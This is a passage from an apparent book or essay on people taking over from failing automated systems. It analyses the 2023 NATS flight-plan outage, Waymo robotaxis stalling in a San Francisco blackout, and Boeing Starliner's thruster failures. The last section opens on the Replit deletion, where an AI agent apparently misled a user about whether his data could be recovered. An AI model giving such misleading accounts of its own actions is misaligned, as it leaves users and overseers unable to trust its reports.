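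The fault log did not reveal their mistake. FPRSA-R had recorded when it went into maintenance mode, along with a mass of data, but no plain statement of what was wrong or which plan was responsible. The incident team asked for more detailed logs at 12:26. The design expert found the error message in them but had never seen it and could not interpret it. The manufacturer could tell from the same logs that one message kept arriving.

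Frequentis Comsoft had made both the message switch and FPRSA-R, and knew how they worked together. NATS's experts knew each machine well but were less familiar with the connection between them, and had no diagram of it readily available. On a second call at 12:51, Frequentis Comsoft asked how NATS had set up the switch and discovered the messages in the pending queue. Seven minutes later it told NATS to move them into a separate queue, which isolated the French Bee plan and let the others through. The computers could then run again, although nobody yet knew why that plan had stopped them.

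Restoring the service took another 89 minutes, partly because the engineers had started the server that did not hold the password database. When the specialist typed the correct password, the server could not verify it, which contributed to a delay of 26 minutes. NATS then tested the system before letting it supply controllers again.

### Keeping traffic safe by hand

While the engineers worked, NATS relied on stored data, manual entry and limits on traffic. The system that supplies the controllers' screens always holds the flight plans for the next four hours, so controllers lost no data at 08:32. But airlines change routes and departure times, and aircraft run early or late, so the stored plans gradually became less accurate, and staff had to enter every change by hand.

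FPRSA-R typically handles 700 to 800 plans an hour when traffic is busy, and staff could enter about 60 by hand. Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, but the incoming plans came out of a single printer in a different format, which staff had to translate as they typed. There were more terminals at Prestwick, the other control centre, but nobody there was trained to enter a complete plan. Staff gave priority to aircraft already in the air, since a controller who receives a call from an aircraft with no flight data has to identify it while separating all the others.

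NATS estimated that after about two hours staff could no longer keep up with the changes. Limits on traffic also have to start well before the stored data runs out, because they only delay departures and don't affect aircraft already in the air. From 11:00 NATS accepted 360 flights an hour, about three quarters of the expected demand. It cut this to 60 from 12:30 and to 30 from 13:00. These limits did not apply to flights from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Staff also exempted 365 individual flights when they judged that controllers could handle them.

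Limiting traffic was a safe state in the most important sense, because it kept the aircraft safe. NATS checked its radar and flight data and found no safety event caused by the failure. But limiting traffic caused problems on the ground. The Civil Aviation Authority panel put the total cost to airlines, passengers and others at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. Many of those affected also learned of the problem late. NATS held its first call with airlines and airports more than three hours after the failure, and a group of regional airports found out from BBC News.

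The panel agreed with NATS that neither safety nor cost justified preparing for more manual entry. NATS calculated that replacing 80 per cent of FPRSA-R's capacity would take about 200 extra staff, working around the clock in the busiest seven months of the year, and would cost £10.75 million a year. It argued that so much typing would also introduce more errors.

### What a specialist on site would have saved

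The specialist's journey to Swanwick took 95 minutes. NATS calculates that if the specialist had already been there and every other step had taken the same time, the engineers would have found the solution at 11:23 instead of 12:58. The 95 minutes saved would have been about 27 per cent of the 355 minutes for which automatic processing was down. NATS thinks it would still have announced the limits on traffic at 10:45.

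This might have prevented a larger share of the harm, because the worst restrictions came late. With 95 minutes saved, the computer would have passed its first tests at 11:51 and returned to service at 12:52. NATS might then never have cut traffic to 60 flights an hour. At about 12:30 Gatwick was asking airlines to cancel 80 per cent of their flights, and at 12:45 Heathrow asked them to cancel all UK, Irish and European flights until 18:00. The airports might not have made these requests if they had known a repair was nearly finished.

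NATS said it would need 102 more engineers, costing £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, to have a specialist on site at Swanwick and Prestwick at all times. The table shows how often a failure as expensive as this one would have to happen for the extra staff to pay for themselves, depending on how much of the cost they would prevent each time.

| Share of the cost prevented | Saving per failure | Failures needed to break even |
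|---|---|---|
| 27 per cent, in line with the time saved | £20m to £27m | One every 1.2 to 2.3 years |
| 50 per cent | £38m to £50m | One every 2.2 to 4.3 years |
| All of it | £75m to £100m | One every 4.4 to 8.7 years |

The panel mentions one earlier major NATS failure, in December 2014, almost nine years before this one. One interval is not much evidence about how often such failures happen, but it suggests that permanent cover would be hard to justify for major failures alone. The case would be stronger if the same specialists also shortened smaller failures, such as the June 2023 fault in one of NATS's local networks, which caused 12,395 minutes of delay.

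NATS could probably have saved as much time without hiring anyone. It acknowledges that staff could have contacted the design expert while the specialist was driving in. If they had done so at 10:12 and the later steps had taken as long as they did, the manufacturer would have joined at 10:58 and isolated the plan at 11:17, six minutes earlier than with a specialist on site. This assumes that the design expert would have answered the phone on a bank holiday, and that nobody needed the failed restarts to rule out other causes.

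Avoiding the limits on traffic altogether would have been much harder. The computer would have had to be running by 10:45. At the speed of the actual repair, NATS would have had to call the manufacturer by 08:57, before the on-site engineer had tried the first reboot. Calling for help sooner could have greatly shortened the disruption, but only better software would reliably have prevented it.

### The recommendation and what followed

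The panel accepted that permanent on-site cover might not be worth the money, but saw a case for it in the busier summer months. It recommended that NATS match the number of engineers on site to flight demand. NATS had based its rosters on planned engineering work, so it had fewer specialists on site on a bank holiday, when there was no maintenance to do but the airports were full.

NATS replied that every day from April to October is very busy, and that suspending routine work on public holidays lets specialists stay at home on call. It also doubted that extra engineers would remain experts, because the present specialists learn their systems by working on projects, and people who mainly waited for faults would not get that practice. Bainbridge made much the same point about operators who only watch a machine. NATS could address this problem by having specialists do some project work during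 weekend shifts, although this would still cost money and might put maintenance work on the busiest days.

When the panel reported, NATS was considering better remote access to critical systems and more support from suppliers rather than permanent cover. Given how the repair went, these may well be the better investments. But in *UK airlines response to Independent report into August 2023 NATS IT failure* (2024), Tim Alderslade, chief executive of the trade body Airlines UK, said that NATS's basic resilience planning and procedures had not been adequate.

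NATS fixed the immediate fault quickly, adding filters to the message switch to catch similar flight plans and installing corrected software in September 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) counts the recommendation on engineers as complete because NATS had revised its incident command structure and role profiles. It mentions no increase in on-site cover. It also counts the review of software diversity as complete but doesn't say whether any backup now runs different software. The authority's *Addendum* (2026) closed the last two open recommendations in June 2026, including one on keeping as much airspace capacity as possible during a failure.

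NATS has had at least one chance to use its new arrangements, during an incident on 30 July 2025. Rob Bishton, the regulator's chief executive, wrote in the 2025 status report that NATS's response had avoided a repeat of the 2023 disruption but showed room for improvement.

NATS plans to replace FPRSA-R and the system it feeds in 2030, fifteen years later than an earlier target. The Civil Aviation Authority panel understood that the staff who know the old systems well enough to maintain them will have retired by then. If the replacement is late again, NATS may have no expert to call at all.

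## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests for help at once

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and too many of Waymo's robotaxis asked for help at once. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, had trained people on duty who could normally answer a car within seconds, whereas NATS had taken hours to reach the people who could explain why one computer had stopped. The cars blocked traffic while they waited, and a few got in the way of fire crews and an ambulance.

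### How a robotaxi asks for help

A Waymo car has no driver to take over. In an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, such as how to get round an obstacle, to a remote assistance centre. A helper there sends advice, which the car can use or reject, and moves on to a question from another car. The helpers do not watch or steer the cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link, so even a short delay can be dangerous. Tesla lets its remote staff do this at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Delay is less dangerous in remote assistance because the car still brakes and avoids collisions by itself.

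The car still has to do something while it waits. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody replies for any reason. Waymo describes a similar rule for a lost connection in its reply to the same questions. But a car whose question is in a queue still has a working connection, so that rule may not have applied in the blackout.

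In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that how regulators classify these cars should depend on what the cars do while they wait for help. He puts a system at Level 4, which needs no human fallback, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

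### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The company designed them to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a helper a request to confirm that it may go.

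Waymo explained what happened three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in their requests for confirmation. The helpers fell behind, and their late answers added to the congestion. Waymo attributed most of the gridlock to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

Witnesses and city officials described a worse evening. Fortune reported that some cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing and others halted in the middle of junctions. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s account of the hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South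 of Market*, gives the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. If Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, some must have stalled more than once.

People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders did this at least twice. SFCTA adds that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In January a Waymo representative had told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's count of at least three vehicles is compatible with that, but a 40-minute ambulance delay is serious.

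The counts of 7,000 crossings and 1,600 stoppages can both be right, because a car that waited five minutes at a dark signal and then drove on might appear in both. Neither count measures how many requests the cars sent. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending the service. The company says it did this because the outage was continuing and officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had heard Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, that he phoned the chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately, and that the company complied. His account suggests that Waymo needed prompting. The cars then pulled over and returned to their depots in waves, and the service resumed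 on Sunday afternoon.

At first, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network between the cars and the helpers. Smith considered that too, and also that the cars might have rejected any advice they received. He also suggested that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were more than its helpers could handle. The backlog Waymo later described fits this last suggestion best, although the evidence for it comes mainly from Waymo.

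### Why the requests came together

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a blocked lane. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each send a request every 20 minutes on average, or 50 a minute in total. If the requests are independent, more than 80 will arrive in fewer than one minute in 10,000. A company that can answer 80 a minute would seem to have plenty of staff on such a day.

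Waymo says in its letter that it plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage. That is sensible when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a blackout makes many cars request help at the same moment, and averages from earlier weeks don't predict how many will. NATS had a similar weakness in its backup computer, which stopped on the same flight plan as the main one. Waymo's four assistance centres can take over each other's work if one fails, but this does not help much when there are more requests than all four can handle together.

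Waymo has not disclosed how many requests came in that evening or how long each took, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. If 40 helpers each take 30 seconds per request, together they can handle 80 requests a minute. If 120 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for a helper.

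| Change to the example | Cleared per minute | Backlog after 10 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| Each request takes 45 seconds | 53 | 667 | 12.5 minutes |
| 20 more helpers start after 5 minutes | 80, then 120 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 more helpers from the start | 120 | 0 | None |
| Cars send a third fewer requests | 80 | 0 | None |

Helpers who arrive late stop the queue from growing but do not clear it. Even if requests fell back to 50 a minute after a ten-minute surge, the original forty helpers would need another 13 minutes to catch up. If each request took only a little longer than usual, perhaps because the junction was chaotic, the wait would more than double.

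Delays during the blackout may have caused further delays. Smith noticed in pictures from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. A helper who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go when it cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Someone then has to work out which car to free first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car separately.

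The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's responses on its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA. In one case the city waited almost an hour. Firefighters and police officers beside stalled cars were often best placed to say which car most urgently needed attention, but they had trouble getting through.

A stationary car is usually safe for its passengers, but one stopped in the middle of a junction can endanger other people, and the danger grows with the number of cars that stop there.

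### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

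Suspending service earlier would probably have helped, because every car that parked early would have been one fewer in the queue later. The benefit would have been smaller than it might seem, though, since cars told to park still have to reach a suitable place, and some would have met more dark signals on the way. Passengers would also have had to find another way home while the city's rail services were reduced.

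Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed its cars, that the requests had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. This concedes much of Koopman's point, because the company had added cars without changing a rule that could make all of them need a person at once. At the March hearing Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for "communication gaps", which is narrower than accepting responsibility for the backlog.

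Waymo changed its software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that cars that have been told about an outage do not need to ask a helper when they come to a dark signal. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a process for deciding which problems to deal with first.

Another robotaxi company, Zoox, describes a more direct safeguard in its letter to Markey. It says it monitors how busy its helpers are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work between centres or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A rule like this could start cutting demand before any manager had decided how serious the blackout was.

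Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Operators would have to show that they can handle a large-scale failure. Cummings also wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations.

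### Letting the car decide alone

There is a good case for Waymo's change. Its cars crossed thousands of dark signals that night, and the company says that in normal operation they resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before a helper answers. A regional warning also helps because a car at a single junction may have trouble telling a dead signal from one it has failed to see properly, and a dead signal is much more likely when the whole district has lost power.

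Helpers can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a helper, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The car was supposed to be able to reject bad advice but did not.

A car that no longer asks for help may keep driving when it should stop. Waymo's cars have done this repeatedly in other situations. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles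 (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways after three of them entered the same closed section of freeway, although Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May.

These cases show that a software error can affect many cars in the same way, just as a blackout can. A helper's bad answer usually affects one car, but a bad rule about dark signals would affect every car in the outage, and the company would receive fewer requests for help that could alert it to the problem. The cases do not show that a helper would have prevented the mistakes, because a car that fails to recognise a closed road may not request help.

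Junctions with dark signals are probably among the better places to remove the human check, because the rule for human drivers is simple and the cars start from a standstill. The remaining difficulty is junctions where the rule doesn't apply, such as those where a police officer is directing traffic.

### What officials asked and what Waymo disclosed

In a letter on 3 February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained that many companies had not disclosed how many remote helpers they employed, where those helpers worked or how many cars each was responsible for. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's helpers were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) then urged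 the Department of Transportation to investigate the use of helpers abroad.

Waymo answered on 17 February that it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team, which handled collisions and dealt with the police, could prompt a stopped car to move. The team could do this to get a car out of a lane on a fast road, moving it a short distance at 2 mph. Waymo had never used this function outside training.

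These figures imply about 43 cars for each helper. This is only a rough guide to the workload because some cars are always off the road and not every helper is qualified to answer every question. Waymo treated its actual ratio and the frequency of requests as confidential, and in March it also refused to give the ratio to San Francisco's supervisors. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their helpers step in.

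The helpers' location had little to do with the blackout, though it attracted much of the political attention. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and a helper abroad, compared with 150 for a helper in the United States, and that gap makes no practical difference when a car has been waiting for several minutes. To judge whether Waymo could handle another surge, a regulator would need the figures Waymo withheld, particularly how many requests its helpers can clear in a minute and how many its cars would send in a citywide emergency.

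### The July fireworks and the November storms

Waymo's cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026, when dozens of them got stuck in traffic near the Presidio after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that they blocked traffic for hours. Faster advice would not have moved the cars with empty batteries, so the company needed to keep cars away or get them out sooner. In response, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for robotaxis during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

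When heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, Waymo acted earlier. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Four days later, with more rain and unusually high tides on the way, Lurie announced that the company had agreed to pause service from the next day, before the storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

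This is close to what Koopman had recommended, and taking the cars off the road prevents a surge of requests to the helpers. But none of these events was a power cut, so they did not test the new handling of dark signals. Waymo also had a weather forecast to act on in November. A substation fire or an earthquake would come without warning, and the cars would already be in traffic with passengers on board.

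## Boeing's Starliner: manual control, then a return without the crew

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost five thrusters while approaching the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. The commander, Butch Wilmore, flew it by hand for about an hour while engineers on the ground got four of the thrusters working again. The automatic system then finished the docking. Three months later, NASA brought the capsule home without a crew. Wilmore and the pilot, Suni Williams, returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days on a trip planned for ten, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*.

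Unlike Waymo's cars, which shared their helpers with a whole fleet during the blackout, Starliner's two astronauts had a control room in Houston to themselves. An independent team later investigated the flight, and NASA published the team's report, partly redacted, on 19 February 2026. NASA declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the ship lost manoeuvrability near the station and because of the cost. Wilmore described the approach in Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). Williams gave fuller accounts in two podcasts, NASA's *A Record-Breaking Astronaut* (2025) and the USS Constitution Museum's *Episode 1*.

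### How the ship lost its forward thrust

A spacecraft near a station has to control its motion in six degrees of freedom. It can move forwards or backwards, left or right, and up or down, and it can turn in pitch, yaw and roll. Small thrusters produce these motions. Each thruster pushes in only one direction, so a spacecraft can lose the ability to speed up but still be able to brake. Starliner had 28 of these thrusters, according to *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*.

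With five thrusters out of use, Starliner could not move forwards and had poor control of pitch and yaw. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the ship could not have docked until some of the thrusters worked again. Williams thought forward thrust was the best kind to lose, because losing it was like having the brakes on. That is fair about the risk of hitting the station, but the crew would also have needed the thrusters to keep the ship pointing the right way on a journey back to Earth, and weak pitch and yaw control made that a serious problem.

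At least some of the five thrusters could still fire. According to Williams, Starliner's fault-handling software stopped using any thruster that gave less than half the expected thrust. The software shut off all five, according to SpaceQ (2026), which reproduces the report's list of technical findings. The crew did not realise at the time that some thrusters were only weak; in training, a thruster had either worked or failed completely.

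Several of Starliner's thrusters weakened during the same approach, probably for the same reasons. The investigators thought that some of the liquid oxidiser had turned to vapour on its way to the thrusters, and that Teflon parts in the valves had bulged and restricted the flow. The guidance system's demands on the thrusters also contributed. In a September 2026 update, NASA blamed a combination of heat and the thrusters' design. Dropping one weak thruster makes sense when healthy ones can do its work, but if many weaken together, software that checks each one separately can leave a ship with less control than the weak thrusters would have provided.

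The report found that manual flying did not specifically contribute to the shut-offs. Williams says the crew used the thrusters in some ways nobody had before, which may have added to the general wear. But these were planned tests, and the flight was meant to find such problems.

### Who was flying

The table follows the approach as Williams describes it.

| Stage | Who was flying | What happened |
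|---|---|---|
| Approach | Automatic system | Thrusters begin to shut off. |
| About 265 metres from the station | Wilmore | Mission control tells him to take over. He can hold the ship still relative to the station. |
| During each thruster test | Nobody | Wilmore takes his hands off the controls while the ground restarts one thruster. |
| Between tests | Wilmore | He keeps the ship pointing at the station. |
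| About 200 metres | Automatic system | With four thrusters recovered, mission control has the crew hand control back. |
| About 10 metres | Automatic system | The ship waits while the docking system lines up. |
| Docking | Automatic system | The ship connects to the station. |

Wilmore took over mainly to stop the automatic system from flying the ship away from the station, which Williams says it would have done after detecting the lost thrusters. By flying manually, he could keep the ship outside the "keep-out sphere", a boundary 200 metres from the station, where a drifting capsule would not hit anything. This was close to a safe state, and it gave the engineers time. The crew skipped the first docking opportunity, at 11:15 a.m. Houston time, and aimed for the next one at 12:33, when the sun would again be behind them.

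Engineers on the ground did the repair, one thruster at a time. Wilmore lined the ship up, Williams told him when to release the controls, and the engineers fired the thruster while the ship floated free. Wilmore then took the controls again. The ship could not turn far, because its cameras had to keep the station in view. After each test, mission control asked whether the crew had heard the thruster fire. They usually could, because the thrusters were just outside the cabin.

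Williams was responsible for the systems displays, the procedures and the radio. Wilmore could not easily talk to the ground because both his hands were busy and he would have had to press a button. If either said no to a step, they waited. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had no such arrangement, and took the controls from each other within seconds.

Wilmore told reporters in July 2024 that Starliner had handled impressively even with five thrusters offline. He had been tempted to rate its precision across all the tests a one on a test pilot's scale, where one is best and ten is worst. That rating is hard to reconcile with the ship's inability to move forwards. He may have meant that it responded precisely in the directions it could still control, and by the last ten metres, which he praised most, four of the five thrusters were working again and the automatic system was flying. Boeing also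 chose which of his remarks to publish, at a time when Williams was still telling reporters she was confident that Starliner would bring them home.

### Handing control back

Neither astronaut was keen to give control back to the automatic system, and Williams remembers her stomach dropping. Both had seen in the simulator how awkward handing back control could be. The system might have been causing the trouble, and it would be flying them towards the station.

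Engineers in mission control could see the pressure inside some of the thrusters, which the cockpit displays did not show. They concluded that the thrusters were at fault and the automatic system was only reacting to them. They also changed the software so that it would keep using thrusters that fell below half power. Without that change, the ship could have lost the same thrusters again a few minutes later, much as NATS's computer kept stopping on the same flight plan.

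The change made the automatic system accept weak thrusters but did not repair them. This was a reasonable risk when the alternative was having no thrusters in that direction. The automatic system could resume only between 195 and 205 metres from the station, at the edge of the keep-out sphere, so if it failed there, Wilmore would have some room to take over again. The ship also had to wait at ten metres for the docking system, and everyone had agreed to use that pause to check that they could still control the ship, and to back out at once if they could not.

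Wilmore might have been able to dock Starliner by hand, and the crew had considered doing so if necessary. But Starliner had docked automatically once before, on its uncrewed flight in 2022, and nobody had ever docked it manually. So the case for handing control back to the automatic system was fairly good, even though Wilmore was flying well.

### The rule they broke

NASA's flight rules required the ship to be able to fly after two failures. Starliner no longer met this requirement in some directions (Williams remembers a couple), but the team let it approach anyway. The flight director in Houston was in charge, but authority would have passed to Wilmore if the radio had failed.

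The rule is meant to keep an out-of-control capsule from striking the station, which is about the size of a football field and has large solar arrays. But backing away would have endangered the crew, because they would then have depended on the same failing thrusters to get home. The investigators agreed that backing off for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thruster problems worse and carried a higher risk to the astronauts' lives. In a letter published by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the team had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules.

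The reasoning for breaking the rule does not seem to have been invented after the docking, though the docking's success makes the decision easier to approve of. Williams says that she and Wilmore both knew during the approach, without discussing it, that they would head for the station even if they lost contact with the ground. They would first have flown closer to see how well they could control the ship. An automatic system following its original instructions would have left, and the crew might not have survived. In the thread *Boeing Starliner*, members of an aviation forum quote a passage saying that the failure could have killed the crew if they and the flight controllers had not acted precisely.

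Few people who take over from a machine are as well prepared as these two astronauts. They had trained for years, including for several emergencies at once, and had flown Starliner by hand for about two hours on launch day. They were already watching the approach and could take over almost immediately, without a briefing. They could also get answers from specialists within moments, which a crew much farther from Earth could not.

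Williams had the procedures book open, but she already knew that it did not cover this fault, and neither she nor the ground could say why the thrusters were failing. She put that question aside and worked on keeping the ship under control. The crew improvised the plan, but they used skills they had practised and had experts on the radio. The docking is therefore poor evidence that a pilot who had just woken up, or a driver who had been watching a film, could have managed something similar.

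### Whether to put the crew back in

Once Starliner had docked, the crew had a far better safe state than a capsule held still by hand. They could live on the station for months while engineers studied the thrusters. NASA wanted to collect as much data as possible before the ship left, because it would not recover the service module, which contained the failed thrusters (NASA, 2024). In the meantime, Starliner remained the crew's lifeboat. This was reasonable despite doubts about the ship, since a damaged ship may be a better choice than a burning station.

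The tests gave mixed results. By early August engineers had fired the thrusters while the ship was docked, and nearly all of them were back to normal. One thruster's thrust had risen from 80 to 98 per cent of its rated level. But at White Sands in New Mexico, engineers put a thruster through simulated trips to and from the station, and it lost thrust much as the ones in orbit had. Its Teflon seal had also bulged, which Steve Stich, the manager of NASA's commercial crew programme, said had "upped the level of discomfort", according to The Space Review. A successful short test firing could not show whether a thruster would keep working through a journey home.

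Williams also had doubts about the ground test, because it used a single thruster, whereas on the ship several sat close together in one housing. She compared this to testing one part of an engine outside the car. She and Wilmore listened in on many of the meetings. A test of the thrusters on the crew module, the part that returns to Earth, was also requested but did not happen while they were docked.

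A pilot could have helped in some situations on the way home. Near the station, Wilmore could have kept the ship steady, as he had earlier when the automatic system would have left, and he could have taken over if the guidance system had failed. But his hand controller used the same thrusters as the automatic system, so he could have done nothing about a thruster that would not fire. The captain of Qantas 72 had been in a similar position when his stick had no effect for two seconds.

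A pilot can make a flight safer for the spacecraft and still be safer travelling another way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an empty Starliner had a 2 per cent chance of being lost on the way home, and that a crew could reduce this to 1.5 per cent. In 200 such returns, crews would save one ship, but three crews would die. The other way home also carries risk, but if it killed one crew in 200, the astronauts would be safer taking it.

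NASA said it decided to return Starliner without its crew because the data were too uncertain to meet its safety and performance requirements for carrying people. By that standard, it did not have to prove that Starliner would fail. Some people in the meetings had felt that NASA was expected to show that the ship was unsafe, when Boeing should have been showing that it was safe.

The decision took most of the summer. This gave the engineers time for tests, but testing did not account for all of the delay, and the process was still disorderly. Interviewees told the investigators about shouting in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the crew's return was decided at one. Boeing and two NASA programmes had overlapping authority. NASA's safety advisory panel thought that declaring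 a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide and how.

The crew also could not wait indefinitely. The station has limited food and clothing and rotates its crews on a schedule, and Williams says that by September they had run out of time to resolve the questions about Starliner. For a couple of weeks after it left, until another capsule arrived with two empty seats, she and Wilmore had no proper seats on the SpaceX capsule at the station. Their emergency plan was to strap themselves to foam on its floor, without spacesuits. The crew could leave a doubtful ship only because they had somewhere to stay and another ship to bring them home.

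### How the empty ship performed

Starliner had to leave the station and return to Earth with nobody aboard to steady it by hand or listen for a thruster firing. The automatic system had to keep enough thrusters in use, and only controllers on the ground could correct it. Starliner had flown without a crew before, and the firings while docked had given some assurance that the thrusters would be in good condition at the start of the return.

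The ship left the station in September 2024 and landed at White Sands about six hours later. At a briefing that nobody from Boeing attended, Stich called it a "bullseye landing" and the entry nearly flawless, but acknowledged that another thruster had failed and that the guidance system had dropped out for a time (Fortune, 2024).

The investigators later took a more serious view of the new failure. The failed thruster was on the crew module, and only one other could still control the ship in that direction. If that one had failed too, a crew aboard would have died. The cause was probably corrosion from leftover propellant, a different fault from the one that had worried NASA all summer.

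Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, since the second thruster kept working. That does not make keeping them off a mistake. NASA had decided it did not understand the ship well enough, and it discovered a previously unknown fault during the return. A test of the crew module's thrusters at the station might have found this fault earlier, but it would not have ruled out others.

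### What earlier flights had left unexplained

Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights. In December 2019 a clock error caused the guidance software to fire the thrusters far too much, which put the ship in the wrong orbit. Ten thrusters failed during that flight. In May 2022 three thrusters at the rear of the service module failed on the way to the station, but the ship had enough others to dock.

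Isaacman wrote that investigators of these flights often stopped at the direct cause, applied a fix, or accepted the failure as an "unexplained anomaly". Some of the diagnoses were wrong. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might exceed the temperatures for which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem and, according to the report, misjudged how severe it was.

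Starliner could survive these failures because it had spare thrusters, which may also have made the failures easier to tolerate. The engineers knew about them, unlike the hidden faults that worried Bainbridge, but there is less pressure to find the cause of a failure when the ship still docks successfully. Poor data also made the cause harder to find, and the investigators recommended recording the thrusters' behaviour at a higher rate.

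The report traced the crewed flight's problems to three organisational causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and did not know the ship well enough. Boeing had not done enough systems engineering, so the thrusters operated outside their tested range. NASA had also accepted more risk because it wanted two companies that could carry astronauts. Isaacman said that NASA shared much of the responsibility because it had accepted the ship and launched the crew.

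Boeing did not dispute the findings. It said it had made substantial progress on the technical faults, had changed its culture in line with the report, and remained committed to flying for NASA.

Isaacman has ruled out flying another crew until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and the propulsion system is fully qualified. The next flight, scheduled for January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*), will carry only cargo and test changes meant to keep the thrusters cooler. Boeing will finish redesigning the thruster valves only after that flight, and NASA plans to put astronauts on the following one, by 2028. Unless NASA adds another uncrewed flight, the new valves will first fly in space with people aboard.

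## Whether a failed AI system can say what went wrong

NASA's engineers worked out what was wrong with Starliner's thrusters from pressure readings and test firings. When an AI agent fails, the person taking over can also ask the agent what went wrong, and it usually answers within seconds in fluent English. In July 2025, an agent's explanation misled a user about whether he could get his data back. It is tempting to rely on such explanations when nobody else present knows what the agent did.

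### The Replit deletion

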